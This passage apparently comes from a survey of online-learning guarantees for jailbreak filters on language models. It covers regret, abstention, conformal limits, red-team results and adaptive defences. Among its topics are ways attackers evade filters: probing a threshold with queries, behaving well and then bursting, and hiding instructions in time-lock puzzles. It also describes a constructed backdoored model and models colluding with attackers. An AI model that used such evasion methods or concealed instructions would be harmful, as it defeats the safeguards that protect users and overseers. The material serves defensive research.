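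The safety condition needs a very small α when jailbreaks are rare. If one request in 100,000 is a jailbreak, a filter that allows everything has an error rate of 0.001%, which easily satisfies α = 1%. An α of one in a million would be stricter, but a single mistake in the first 999,999 requests would then violate the condition. SCOUT's safety margin is also far too large for such a small α. With δ = 5%, the published formula would have reviewers check at least the first 34 trillion requests.

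Adaptive attackers violate SCOUT's assumptions about the data. SCOUT assumes that each patient is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, in which every combination of features has a density between m and M. It also assumes that the probability of illness follows a fixed logistic curve. This lets SCOUT learn from uncertain cases and extend the curve to cases it never tests.

A jailbreaker can choose the features of a request after studying earlier refusals. Suppose jailbreaks make up 2% of traffic and all look so harmless that SCOUT allows them without review. The real error rate is then at least 2%, double the limit of 1%. The requests that reviewers see still fit the old curve, so SCOUT's estimate of its error rate stays below 1%. Baharav and colleagues leave adversarial data to future work. Until someone extends the guarantee, a moderator using SCOUT would need separate random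 audits of the requests it allows without review. Jailbreaks making up 2% of traffic would show up quickly in such an audit, but at one request in 100,000 they would be as hard to find as in the table above.

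## Guarantees on the number and severity of failures

Regret compares totals, so a moderator can have low regret and still suffer one very large failure. Suppose that an ordinary missed jailbreak does 1 unit of harm, a missed request for detailed help with a biological weapon does 1,000, and a wrong block does 0.01. Over a million requests, three filters do this:

| Filter | Ordinary misses | Weapons misses | Wrong blocks | Total harm | Regret | Worst single failure |
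|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 400 | 0 | 0.01 |

Filters A and B have equal regret, but B's worst failure is a thousand times larger than A's. The moderator has to divide every harm value by 1,000 to keep losses between 0 and 1. Hedge's bound of 1,073 for ten filters then allows 1,073 weapons misses, or more than a million units of harm. Ordinary misses couldn't cause that much harm even if every request were a jailbreak. If the moderator instead counts every miss as 1, Filter B looks a thousand times better than Filter A.

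A limit on the number of weapons misses, or on the harm from any one failure, would distinguish A from B. Researchers have proved limits on the number, rate or size of failures, usually under stronger assumptions than Hedge needs.

### Low regret with no upper limit on the error

Low regret and a good worst case can even conflict. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, proves this for a problem in control engineering. A controller tries to keep a number x, such as a machine's distance from its target position, close to zero. At each step

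xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where uₜ is the controller's correction and wₜ is a disturbance between −1 and 1 that an adversary picks. The number a is fixed, but the controller knows only that it lies between −Δ and Δ. Ho shows that the best limit any controller can guarantee on the size of x is 1 + Δ.

The first part of the paper's Proposition 10 takes the controller that achieves this limit and adds deliberate jolts at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the one before. A mistake is counted whenever the size of x goes more than slightly above 1. Each jolt causes at most three mistakes, so a million steps, which include 19 jolts, produce at most 57 mistakes plus a constant. Regret grows only like log T, but the jolts push x further from zero each time, without limit.

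The second part considers the controller with the best worst case, and its loss at each step is the size of x. Let Δ = 4 and a = 1, and suppose the adversary pushes x to 0.2 and then does nothing. Because x is so small, the next steps are consistent with every possible a. The controller keeps its estimate of a at 0, makes no correction, and leaves x at 0.2 forever. A controller that knew a would have returned x to zero at the next step. The regret is therefore 0.2 per step, or about 200,000 over a million steps, although x can never go beyond 5. Ho also proves that a controller with jolts can have regret of order √T under this second loss, so the conflict does not come from using different losses in the two parts.

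The first part also applies to filters. A moderator who tried a much looser filter on requests 2, 4, 8 and so on would run it only 19 times in a million requests. That hardly affects the regret, but one of those requests could be the weapons miss. The difference is that a moderator's loss is capped at 1, so the recorded loss can't grow without limit, and any harm beyond the assumed maximum isn't counted.

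The second part applies more to the control problem than to a content filter. Ho's best controller never experiments, because any disturbance that does serious damage also reveals *a*, but a filter may learn nothing from a jailbreak it misses. The controller also relies on *a* staying the same. If *a* could change at every step and Δ were 1 or more, no controller could guarantee any limit. Jailbreakers who invent new methods are closer to that case.

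### Halving and its failure

If one of the K filters is perfect, a method called Halving limits the moderator's total number of mistakes. The moderator follows the majority vote of all the filters that have never been wrong. When the vote is wrong, at least half of those filters were wrong too, and the moderator discards them. With 1,024 filters, the vote can be wrong at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 times, however many requests the service handles. For infinite sets of filters, Littlestone proved that the best limit a deterministic learner can guarantee equals the Littlestone dimension.

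The argument assumes that the perfect filter classifies every request correctly as it arrives. When people adapt their requests to the filter in use, the perfect filter may be right only about requests that people wrote in response to it. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) shows that Halving can then make a mistake in every round.

In a version of their example for filters, a sensitive question has five standard forms, and each of five filters allows a different one and rejects the rest. A harmless sender can use any form, so any filter running alone would let them through once they used the form it allows. But four of the five filters reject each form, so a majority vote blocks the sender whichever form they use. Since no filter would have made this mistake alone, Halving discards none of them and repeats the mistake with the next harmless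 sender.

No deterministic method does well in this game. If the moderator allows a form, the adversary sends a harmful request that fits only that form, which rules out only one filter. With 1,024 forms and filters, the adversary can force 1,023 mistakes instead of ten.

Ahmadi and colleagues get a better limit when each request has few possible rewordings. They use a biased vote, which allows a request if at least a small share of the remaining filters would allow it. If senders can reword a request in at most r ways and the share is set to 1/(r + 2), every mistake rules out at least that share of the remaining filters. For r = 10 and 1,024 filters, the moderator makes at most 79 mistakes.

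For ordinary language, r is enormous. With a million rewordings, the same calculation gives a limit of about seven million mistakes. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) points out that a learner can simply try the filters one at a time and discard each after its first mistake. This method makes at most K − 1 mistakes, or 1,023 here, and the moderator doesn't need to know how people can reword their requests.

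In *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024) find the fewest mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee for any set of filters and any set of possible rewordings, if some filter is perfect. This number equals the strategic Littlestone dimension, which is the depth of the largest plan with more than two branches at each exchange. The plan needs the extra branches because one original request can lead to different mistakes depending on which reworded version the filter lets in. The dimension can be finite even when the number of filters, their ordinary Littlestone dimension and the number of rewordings are all infinite.

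*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, even a learner that makes random choices must make at least on the order of min(dr, √(dT)) mistakes in expectation, where d is the ordinary Littlestone dimension, r is the number of rewordings and T is the number of rounds. When T is large enough, this bound is of order dr, so it still grows in proportion to the number of rewordings.

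The 2023 paper proves that if no filter is perfect, a deterministic learner may make r times as many mistakes as the best filter. A learner who draws a filter at random and shows it to the sender can limit regret to order T^(3/4), even against an adaptive adversary. If senders know only the probabilities of drawing each filter, regret can be linear in T. Showing the filter helps because harmless people can then fit their requests to it.

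Podimata describes a method for linear filters, which are infinite in number, that relies on a different assumption. The method, called the Strategic Perceptron, makes a bounded number of mistakes if a clear gap separates harmful from harmless requests. The bound depends on the width of the gap and on how far people can shift their requests. Jailbreakers, however, write requests meant to fall on the harmless side of any such gap.

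All these limits also require the moderator to find out about its mistakes, including missed jailbreaks.

### Permission to abstain

Instead of allowing or blocking a request, a moderator can abstain, for example by sending it to a human reviewer or a less capable model. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) examines how much this option helps. In the paper's setting, ordinary requests come independently from one fixed distribution, and an adversary can inject any number of others among them. The moderator never finds out which requests were injected. It is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only on ordinary requests. Some rule in a known set labels every request correctly, including the injected ones, and the moderator sees the correct label after each decision.

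If content is harmful exactly when its score is above some fixed but unknown threshold, a moderator can avoid all mistakes by abstaining when it is unsure. It abstains whenever a score lies between the highest score known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful. Outside that gap, past outcomes leave only one possible answer.

The moderator also rarely abstains on ordinary requests. Once n of them have arrived, the newest is equally likely to have any rank by score. It can fall in the gap only if it is the closest to the correct threshold on its own side, which happens with probability at most 2/n. Injected requests can only narrow the gap, so this bound still holds. Adding up these probabilities over a million ordinary requests gives at most about 28 abstentions on average. Without the option to abstain, a moderator facing the earlier halving plan would be wrong half the time on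 average.

For other sets of filters, the results depend on the *VC dimension*, d, the largest number of requests that the set can sort into allowed and blocked in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and p + 1 for linear filters with p features. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary requests, Goel and colleagues' algorithm makes at most d² ln T mistakes and at most 6d abstentions on ordinary requests, on average. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve both numbers. Their algorithm works like this:

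1. Keep a list of the rules that could still be correct, and measure how much uncertainty remains. The measure adds up, for each k from 0 to d, the probability that the listed rules could sort k fresh ordinary requests in every possible way, multiplied by βᵏ. The learner chooses β.
2. When a request arrives, calculate how much uncertainty would remain if it were harmful and if it were harmless.
3. If both numbers are above three quarters of the current uncertainty, abstain. Otherwise, give the answer with the larger number.
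4. After a mistake, remove the rules that gave the wrong answer.

After a mistake, the remaining uncertainty is the smaller of the two numbers, so each mistake cuts the uncertainty by at least a quarter. The uncertainty starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and can't fall below 1, so the filter makes at most d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3) mistakes. This bound holds in every game, not just on average, even if the adversary reacts to everything that has happened. An ordinary request makes both numbers large with probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of abstentions on ordinary requests is at most 2T/β.

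For d = 10 and a million requests, setting β = T gives:

| Algorithm | Mistakes | Abstentions on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | 1,382 | 60 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | 480 | 2 |

A company has plenty of stored traffic for estimating the distribution, but that traffic includes jailbreaks. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that a learner who doesn't know the distribution must sometimes accept errors of order √T over T rounds, even with a VC dimension of 1. Their proof divides a million rounds into 1,000 blocks. Each block has 1,000 kinds of request, only one of which gets a different label from the rest. The adversary picks one block at random to be the ordinary traffic and injects all the others. Until the exceptional kind appears, any answer has about a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Abstaining is an error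 only if the current block is the ordinary one, which also has a one in 1,000 chance. Either way, the learner expects an error of order 1/1,000 per round, or several hundred in total.

In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) name content moderation as a possible use of abstention. They gave the first guarantee that covers every set of filters with finite VC dimension d and doesn't require a known distribution, as long as the adversary fixes the injected requests in advance. Blanchard and colleagues later found the best possible tradeoff against such adversaries. Over T requests, it is T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) abstentions on ordinary requests, up to constant factors, where the learner can choose α. With d = 10 and a million requests, α = 1/4 gives about 32 mistakes and 316,000 abstentions.

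Jailbreakers who adapt are harder to handle when the distribution is unknown. In that case, Blanchard and colleagues' bound on mistakes for linear filters with p features includes a term of order p⁵(ln T)⁵. With ten features and a million requests, that term is about 50 billion, ignoring the constant. It is not yet known whether every set of filters with finite VC dimension d has a guarantee against adaptive injections. The algorithms also generally take time exponential in d.

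The theory doesn't penalize abstaining on injected requests, but reviewers still have to read them. Someone who sends 100,000 strange requests could overwhelm the reviewers without causing any errors as the theory defines them. Blocking all such requests would spare the reviewers, but it would also block legitimate users whose requests have become unusual since the company estimated the distribution of requests.

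The other mismatch is in the feedback. Blanchard and colleagues have a version for learners who see the correct label after every answer but not after abstaining. A moderator instead usually lacks labels for the requests it allows, as in apple tasting.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

When one failure could be catastrophic, even a very low average risk may be too high. Suppose each request has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The average loss per request is tiny, but the chance of handling a million requests without a catastrophe is only about e^(−10), or one in 22,000. To raise that chance to 99%, the average risk per request would have to be about one in 100 million.

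*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies payoffs across rounds instead of adding them. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product is the chance of avoiding it altogether. The learner may ask a mentor what to do a limited number of times. For a moderator, the mentor could be an expert who reads a request before the model answers it.

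The paper proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online model, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help tend to zero. Because the regret applies to the product, it limits the extra risk over the whole game, not just in each round.

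*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to situations where actions permanently change what can happen later. Regret and the number of questions to the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The mentor can therefore help with the kind of irreversible first choice that makes low policy regret impossible in general. But the mentor would have to know which choice is safe, and no expert can say in advance which filter will provoke jailbreakers least.

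The 2025 result relies on the learner applying what the mentor said about one situation to similar ones. Jailbreakers try to exploit this by making a harmful request resemble one that an expert has approved. A moderator that treats small differences as new situations avoids this mistake but has to ask the expert about far more requests. The learner is also only as safe as its mentor, so the moderator has no protection if the expert approves a disguised weapons request.

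### Limits on the error rate

*Conformal* methods use past errors to set a threshold that keeps the error rate near a target, α. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, sort such methods by when their guarantees hold:

| Guarantee | What it limits | Arbitrary sequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-horizon | Errors on new data that resemble a calibration set | No |
| Marginal | The chance of an error at each moment, taken separately | No |
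| Long-run average | The average error rate over a long run | Yes |
| Anytime | The error rate at every moment at once | Depends on the method's other assumptions |

Fixed-horizon methods usually require *exchangeable* data, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely. Jailbreakers who change their requests after seeing the filter violate this assumption, which long-run methods don't need.

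Suppose a moderator wants missed jailbreaks to be at most 0.1% of all requests. The moderator gives the filter a strictness level, where 0 or less allows everything and 1 or more blocks everything. The level rises by 0.01 × 0.999 after each miss and falls by 0.01 × 0.001 after any other request. If it starts at 0, the level after T requests is 0.01 × (misses − 0.001T). It can never exceed 1.01, because once it reaches 1 the filter blocks everything and misses nothing. So the filter misses at most 0.001T + 101 jailbreaks, or 1,101 in a million requests. This limit holds regardless of who sends the requests or why, as long as the moderator sees every miss.

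Such a limit allows bursts of successful attacks. If nobody attacks during the first 900,000 requests, the level falls to −9. Jailbreakers can then succeed about 1,000 times in a row before the filter blocks everything, and the average stays within the limit. If the moderator never lets the level fall below 0, a burst ends after 101 successful attacks, and the overall limit still holds.

A moderator could also meet the 0.1% target without reading any requests, by allowing every thousandth one and blocking the rest. At most 0.1% of requests can then be missed jailbreaks, whatever people send, but the service is useless. A long-run rate of missed jailbreaks therefore means little without a limit on wrong blocks.

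Khosravi and Huo count errors as a share of the answers a system releases, so blocking most requests at random doesn't lower that share. Their example is a hospital whose language model answers clinical questions. An automatic *verifier* checks each answer for problems such as a dangerous dose, and at most 5% of the released answers may fail the check. The model keeps learning while in use, so its error rate can change.

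Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, tests several confidence thresholds at once:

1. Each threshold starts with an imaginary stake of 1, which the method bets on the threshold being safe.
2. The stake grows a little when an answer that the threshold would release passes the check, and shrinks a lot when one fails.
3. If a threshold is unsafe throughout, its stake has at most a small, known chance of ever reaching a certain level. The method therefore treats any threshold at or above that level as safe.
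4. The system uses the most permissive of these thresholds, or releases nothing if there are none.

With a 5% limit and a fixed bet of 0.5, each pass multiplies the stake by 1.025 and each failure multiplies it by 0.525. If the method tests 15 thresholds and allows a 5% chance of wrongly approving one, a stake has to reach about 494, which takes 252 passes in a row. The published method adjusts the size of its bets as it learns.

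Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the share of released answers that fail stays below α plus a shrinking margin at every moment. In tests on eight specialist benchmarks, their method was the only one of ten that always met its error guarantee without refusing to release anything. The tests included sixteen adversarial orderings, but a jailbreaker can also write new requests after seeing which ones got through.

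The guarantee assumes that less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, and that the risk at each threshold changes only by a limited amount between restarts of the test, so it doesn't cover arbitrary sequences. An attacker could behave well until the system approves a permissive threshold and then exploit it. With the fixed bet above, a stake that has grown through 10,000 passes would survive 373 failures in a row, and failures would still make up less than 5% of the answers. Restarting the stakes regularly shortens such bursts.

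The method also works better for common errors than for rare ones. With a limit of one failure in 100,000, the same bet would need about 1.2 million passes in a row to approve a threshold. After a million released answers, that limit would allow ten failures, but the main part of the margin, ignoring its constant, would allow about 2,400 more.

The verifier is the hardest part to supply for jailbreaks. A hospital can check the dose in a model's answer against a table, but a moderator who had an automatic check that recognised every jailbreak could use that check as the filter.

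## How good the best available filter is

No company has an automatic check that recognises every jailbreak, and a regret bound doesn't measure how far the available filters fall short of one. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests are jailbreaks, and the best of ten filters misses 9,000 of them but never blocks a legitimate request. With the learning rate tuned to that loss, Hedge's regret is at most 206, but the moderator may still miss 92% of the jailbreaks. If the company adds an eleventh filter that misses only ten, the limit on the moderator's total loss drops from 9,206 to about 19.

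A better filter helps far more here than a better learning algorithm, but there may be a limit to how good a filter can be.

### A limit on fast filters

A *prompt filter* reads a request before the model answers it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model.

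The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages that can't be read until later. They are quick to make but slow to solve, and using many computers at once doesn't speed up the solving. In the standard version, the solver gets a number n, the product of two secret primes, and must square another number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n.

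A small puzzle might use n = 77, a starting number of 2, and t = 10. A solver who doesn't know that 77 is 7 × 11 has to do ten squarings modulo 77: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The puzzle's maker knows the primes, so they can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. Although 77 is easy to factor, with primes hundreds of digits long and t set to a billion, the solver needs a billion consecutive steps and the maker needs a few thousand.

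In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Harmless prompts vary a great deal in their wording, so a program that writes them makes many random choices.
2. A message locked in a puzzle looks random to anyone who hasn't had time to solve it.
3. The locked message can therefore take the place of the random choices, and the resulting prompts look like any others.
4. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the message, solves the puzzle and obeys the instruction inside. On harmless prompts, it almost always behaves exactly like an ordinary model.

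A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle has to block harmless prompts and prompts with hidden instructions at almost the same rate. If it blocks 0.1% of the harmless prompts, it also blocks only about 0.1% of the ones with hidden instructions. A moderator could run Hedge on a thousand such filters and have almost no regret while missing nearly all of these attacks.

The argument's weak point is its constructed model, which was designed to look for hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues accept that the model is contrived, but reply that contrived flaws have become real before, citing a weakness in Ethereum's smart contracts that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't make it likely that a company's own model behaves this way. The theorem rules out a fast prompt filter that is guaranteed to work for every model, but leaves open the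 possibility of a fast filter that works for one particular model.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the model. If the puzzle takes t steps, the filter must take fewer than about t^ε, for some fixed ε below 1. For example, if ε = 1/2 and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter must take fewer than about a million. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that always takes a quarter as many steps as the model. But Ball and colleagues point out a different problem with slower filters. If a filter is as powerful as the model, the company has to explain why it trusts the filter more, or why it doesn't use the filter as the model.

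Checking the model's answers can also work, at least when harm is easy to recognise. When harm is hard to recognise, a second theorem applies, and an answer filter can fail even if it is slower than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Plainly written instructions for making a weapon are much easier to judge.

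The theorem also assumes that the filter can't read the model's internal computation while it runs, but Anthropic's linear probe does. The constructed model has to unlock the hidden instruction before it can follow it. At that point the instruction exists somewhere in the model's computation, and a probe might detect it, though nobody has proved that one would. Probes also take little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

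Ball and colleagues have stronger results for models that collude with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. No efficient prompt filter, even one slower than the model, can then detect the attacker's hidden instructions. This would matter to a company that suspected someone of tampering with its model during training.

### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

The formal proof assumes that the squaring puzzle is slow for anyone who can't factor n. A filter with a fast factoring method could take the maker's shortcut. In late 2026, AI companies reported two sets of discoveries that might seem to threaten this assumption.

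Lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, underlie the newest encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no better attack for ordinary computers and no better quantum attack on lattices without that structure. The time-lock puzzle based on squaring doesn't use lattices. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem works with those.

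The other discoveries are still mostly secret. In a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice results, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the systems. RSA, a widely used encryption method, would matter most here because it also relies on the difficulty of factoring.

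The public evidence on RSA is mixed but mostly reassuring. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, issued a warning that covered RSA (Constantin 2026, *Prince: 'assume anything that uses RSA' after NSA encryption guidance*). He then retreated to telling people to follow the guidelines of the US National Security Agency (Shostack 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Those guidelines suggest RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet upgrade (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from them that a different method, 256-bit elliptic curves, is probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He writes that RSA "might" be fine for now (Valsorda 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*).

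As of 5 December 2026, there is no public evidence that the squaring puzzle has become easy, although a large enough quantum computer would make it so. If it did become easy, that would remove one proof that good fast filters are impossible for some models, but it wouldn't give anyone a good filter.

### What red-teamers found

No theorem establishes how good a particular filter is, so companies pay people to attack it. These *red-teamers* report what they find instead of misusing it.

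*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early filter at Anthropic, a prototype with one classifier for requests and another for answers. A language model wrote the training examples from a set of rules about permitted and prohibited content. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten prohibited questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The best attempt got six answers that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

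One report looked like a successful jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Guarantees about the choice of classifier don't cover such errors.

The prototype refused many more requests than later versions. An improved version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. The red-teamers spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, so the paper's two best-known results, the long resistance to attack and the low refusal rate, come from different systems.

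Cunningham and colleagues used similar tests to compare four systems. They count a *high-risk vulnerability* when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Real requests refused | Computing overhead (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
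| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last row of the table shows the system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. The paper contrasts its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the version of the older design in the table refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

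The differences in robustness are less certain than their decimal places make them look. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the first, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the system in the third row, they would find one or none almost half the time. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but they aren't, because red-teamers learn as they go. The team also changed the questions and the payments between tests.

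Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no attack that got all eight questions answered in half the usual detail. The bounty programme had found no attack that strong on the third system either, despite almost three times as many attempts. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss a universal jailbreak that more skilled attackers could find.

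The 0.05% refusal rate has a different limitation. It comes from a month-long *shadow deployment*, in which a filter scores real traffic without acting on the scores. Users had no refusals to respond to, so the figure, like the secret comparison in standard regret, doesn't account for how they would adapt to the filter.

Tests on stored attacks have the same gap, because stored attacks can't react to the filter and so act as an oblivious adversary. Cunningham and colleagues ran several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and only about 1.4% of the attacks got past the best probe. In the same data, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. When building a list of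 filters, adding one with different weaknesses can therefore improve the best available option more than adding another strong filter of the same type.

### The price of a jailbreak

Anthropic's tests compare its own systems with each other. The research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four companies' models in July 2026, running the same attacks against each. Its toolkit combined known methods automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimates what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one:

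| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 in cybersecurity, $58 across all domains tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a lower limit and applies only to this way of searching. FAR.AI tested a sample of attacks, and its headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The tests also covered all of each model's safeguards, including its training to refuse, so they don't measure the filters alone.

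FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails against one model will try others, so overall safety depends heavily on the weakest models. A single company's regret leaves out harm done with other companies' models. If a strict filter drives jailbreakers to a competitor, the moderator's losses fall, which counts as an improvement under policy regret even though the harm may only have moved to the competitor.

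### Why effort isn't regret

Hours, attempts and dollars measure what attackers spend before their first success. The moderator's losses depend mostly on what happens afterwards.

Suppose one company's filter costs $14,000 to break and another's costs $58. The first company takes 30 days to patch a new jailbreak, and the second takes an hour. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, people use it 1,000 times a day until the patch. Each jailbreak then causes 30,000 misses at the first company and about 42 at the second. To cause 30,000 misses at the second company, attackers would have to find 720 jailbreaks, for almost $42,000, about three times what it would cost them at the first. But the second filter is still far cheaper to beat for someone who needs only one set of answers.

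Regret also depends on how the alternative filters perform, so none of these figures determines it. If every other filter on the first company's list has the same weakness, the company's standard regret is zero despite the 30,000 misses.

Attack costs help predict whether people will attack at all. In the leader-follower models, an attacker compares the gain from an attack with its cost. Someone who values success at $1,000 won't knowingly spend $14,000 on it, though a criminal organisation might value success enough to spend that much.

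Theorists have also studied how many queries it takes to get past a classifier. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered an attacker who can submit messages to a fixed filter, see which ones it blocks, and look for an allowed message close to the one they wanted to send. Lowd and Meek proved that, for some linear filters, the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues later extended this to filters whose blocked or allowed region is convex, and showed that the attacker doesn't need to work out the filter's whole boundary.

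An attacker may need few queries because each answer can rule out half the remaining possibilities. Ten yes-or-no answers can locate a threshold to within a thousandth of its range, and twenty can locate it to within a millionth. A moderator therefore gains little by making a threshold more precise, and more by revealing less in each response. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, prove a lower limit on the number of queries that is inversely proportional to the information in each response, so halving that information doubles the limit.

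The results on linear and convex filters assume that an attacker can adjust each feature directly. A jailbreaker instead chooses words, and has to keep the request's purpose intact. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, red-teamers made about 53,000 attempts per high-risk vulnerability on the weakest system and 198,000 on the strongest, far more than those results would suggest. A moderator can make that many attempts harder by limiting accounts. If every failed attempt triggered a flag and the moderator suspended an account after 20 flags, 198,000 attempts would require almost 10,000 accounts.

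### Defences that learn during an attack

A filter that changes between queries may also make earlier answers less useful to the attacker. Two research groups have built defences that do this.

The defence that Kaneko and colleagues published in October 2025 rewrites each prompt before it reaches the main model. They first train a small language model to turn disguised harmful requests back into plain ones, then reward it when the main model answers harmless prompts and refuses harmful ones. During use, the system updates the rewriting model after every five prompts. It treats any prompt the main model refused as harmful and adjusts the rewriting model to make refusal more likely. An attack sends many similar prompts in a row, which could push the rewriting model too far in one direction, so the system shrinks any part of an update that repeats recent updates. It also trains the rewriting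 model on stored harmful and harmless prompts to prevent forgetting.

Kaneko and colleagues tested the defence against automated attacks that revise their prompts after each response. These are the success rates according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, with ranges covering the different attack methods:

| Main model | No defence | Rewriting without updates | Rewriting with updates |
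|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62–73% | 40–47% | 23–33% |
| OLMo 2 | 78–90% | 48–58% | 32–38% |
| Llama 3 | 91–99% | 45–62% | 30–36% |

Updating clearly helps, and it hardly affects performance on harmless prompts, where the models did better with the defence than without it but slightly worse than with rewriting alone. Even with updates, 23% to 38% of the attacks succeeded, which would be far too many for weapons requests.

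The update rule learns from refusals, which it recognises by searching the answer for any of 208 phrases. A successful jailbreak produces no refusal, so the system learns nothing from the failures that matter most. When the main model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the update makes the same mistake more likely, and only the practice on stored prompts counteracts this.

Kaneko and colleagues support the method with experiments but don't give a regret bound. Similar step-by-step updates have regret bounds of order √T when the loss is convex, but a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. The impossibility results also apply to filters that rewrite prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that such a filter can fail if someone can hide a signal in the text that survives the edits.

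Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, take almost the opposite approach and learn from successful attacks. Their system, from August 2026, keeps a written list of rules, which starts empty:

1. A language model labels the form of an incoming request, either as harmless or as a type of disguise.
2. The system looks up at most two relevant rules and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or refuse.
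3. After the main model responds, a judge scores the response for harm from 1 to 10.
4. If the score is 7 or more and the request didn't have the harmless label, the system writes a new rule. The rule describes the disguise and not the topic, so it can also stop requests about other topics.

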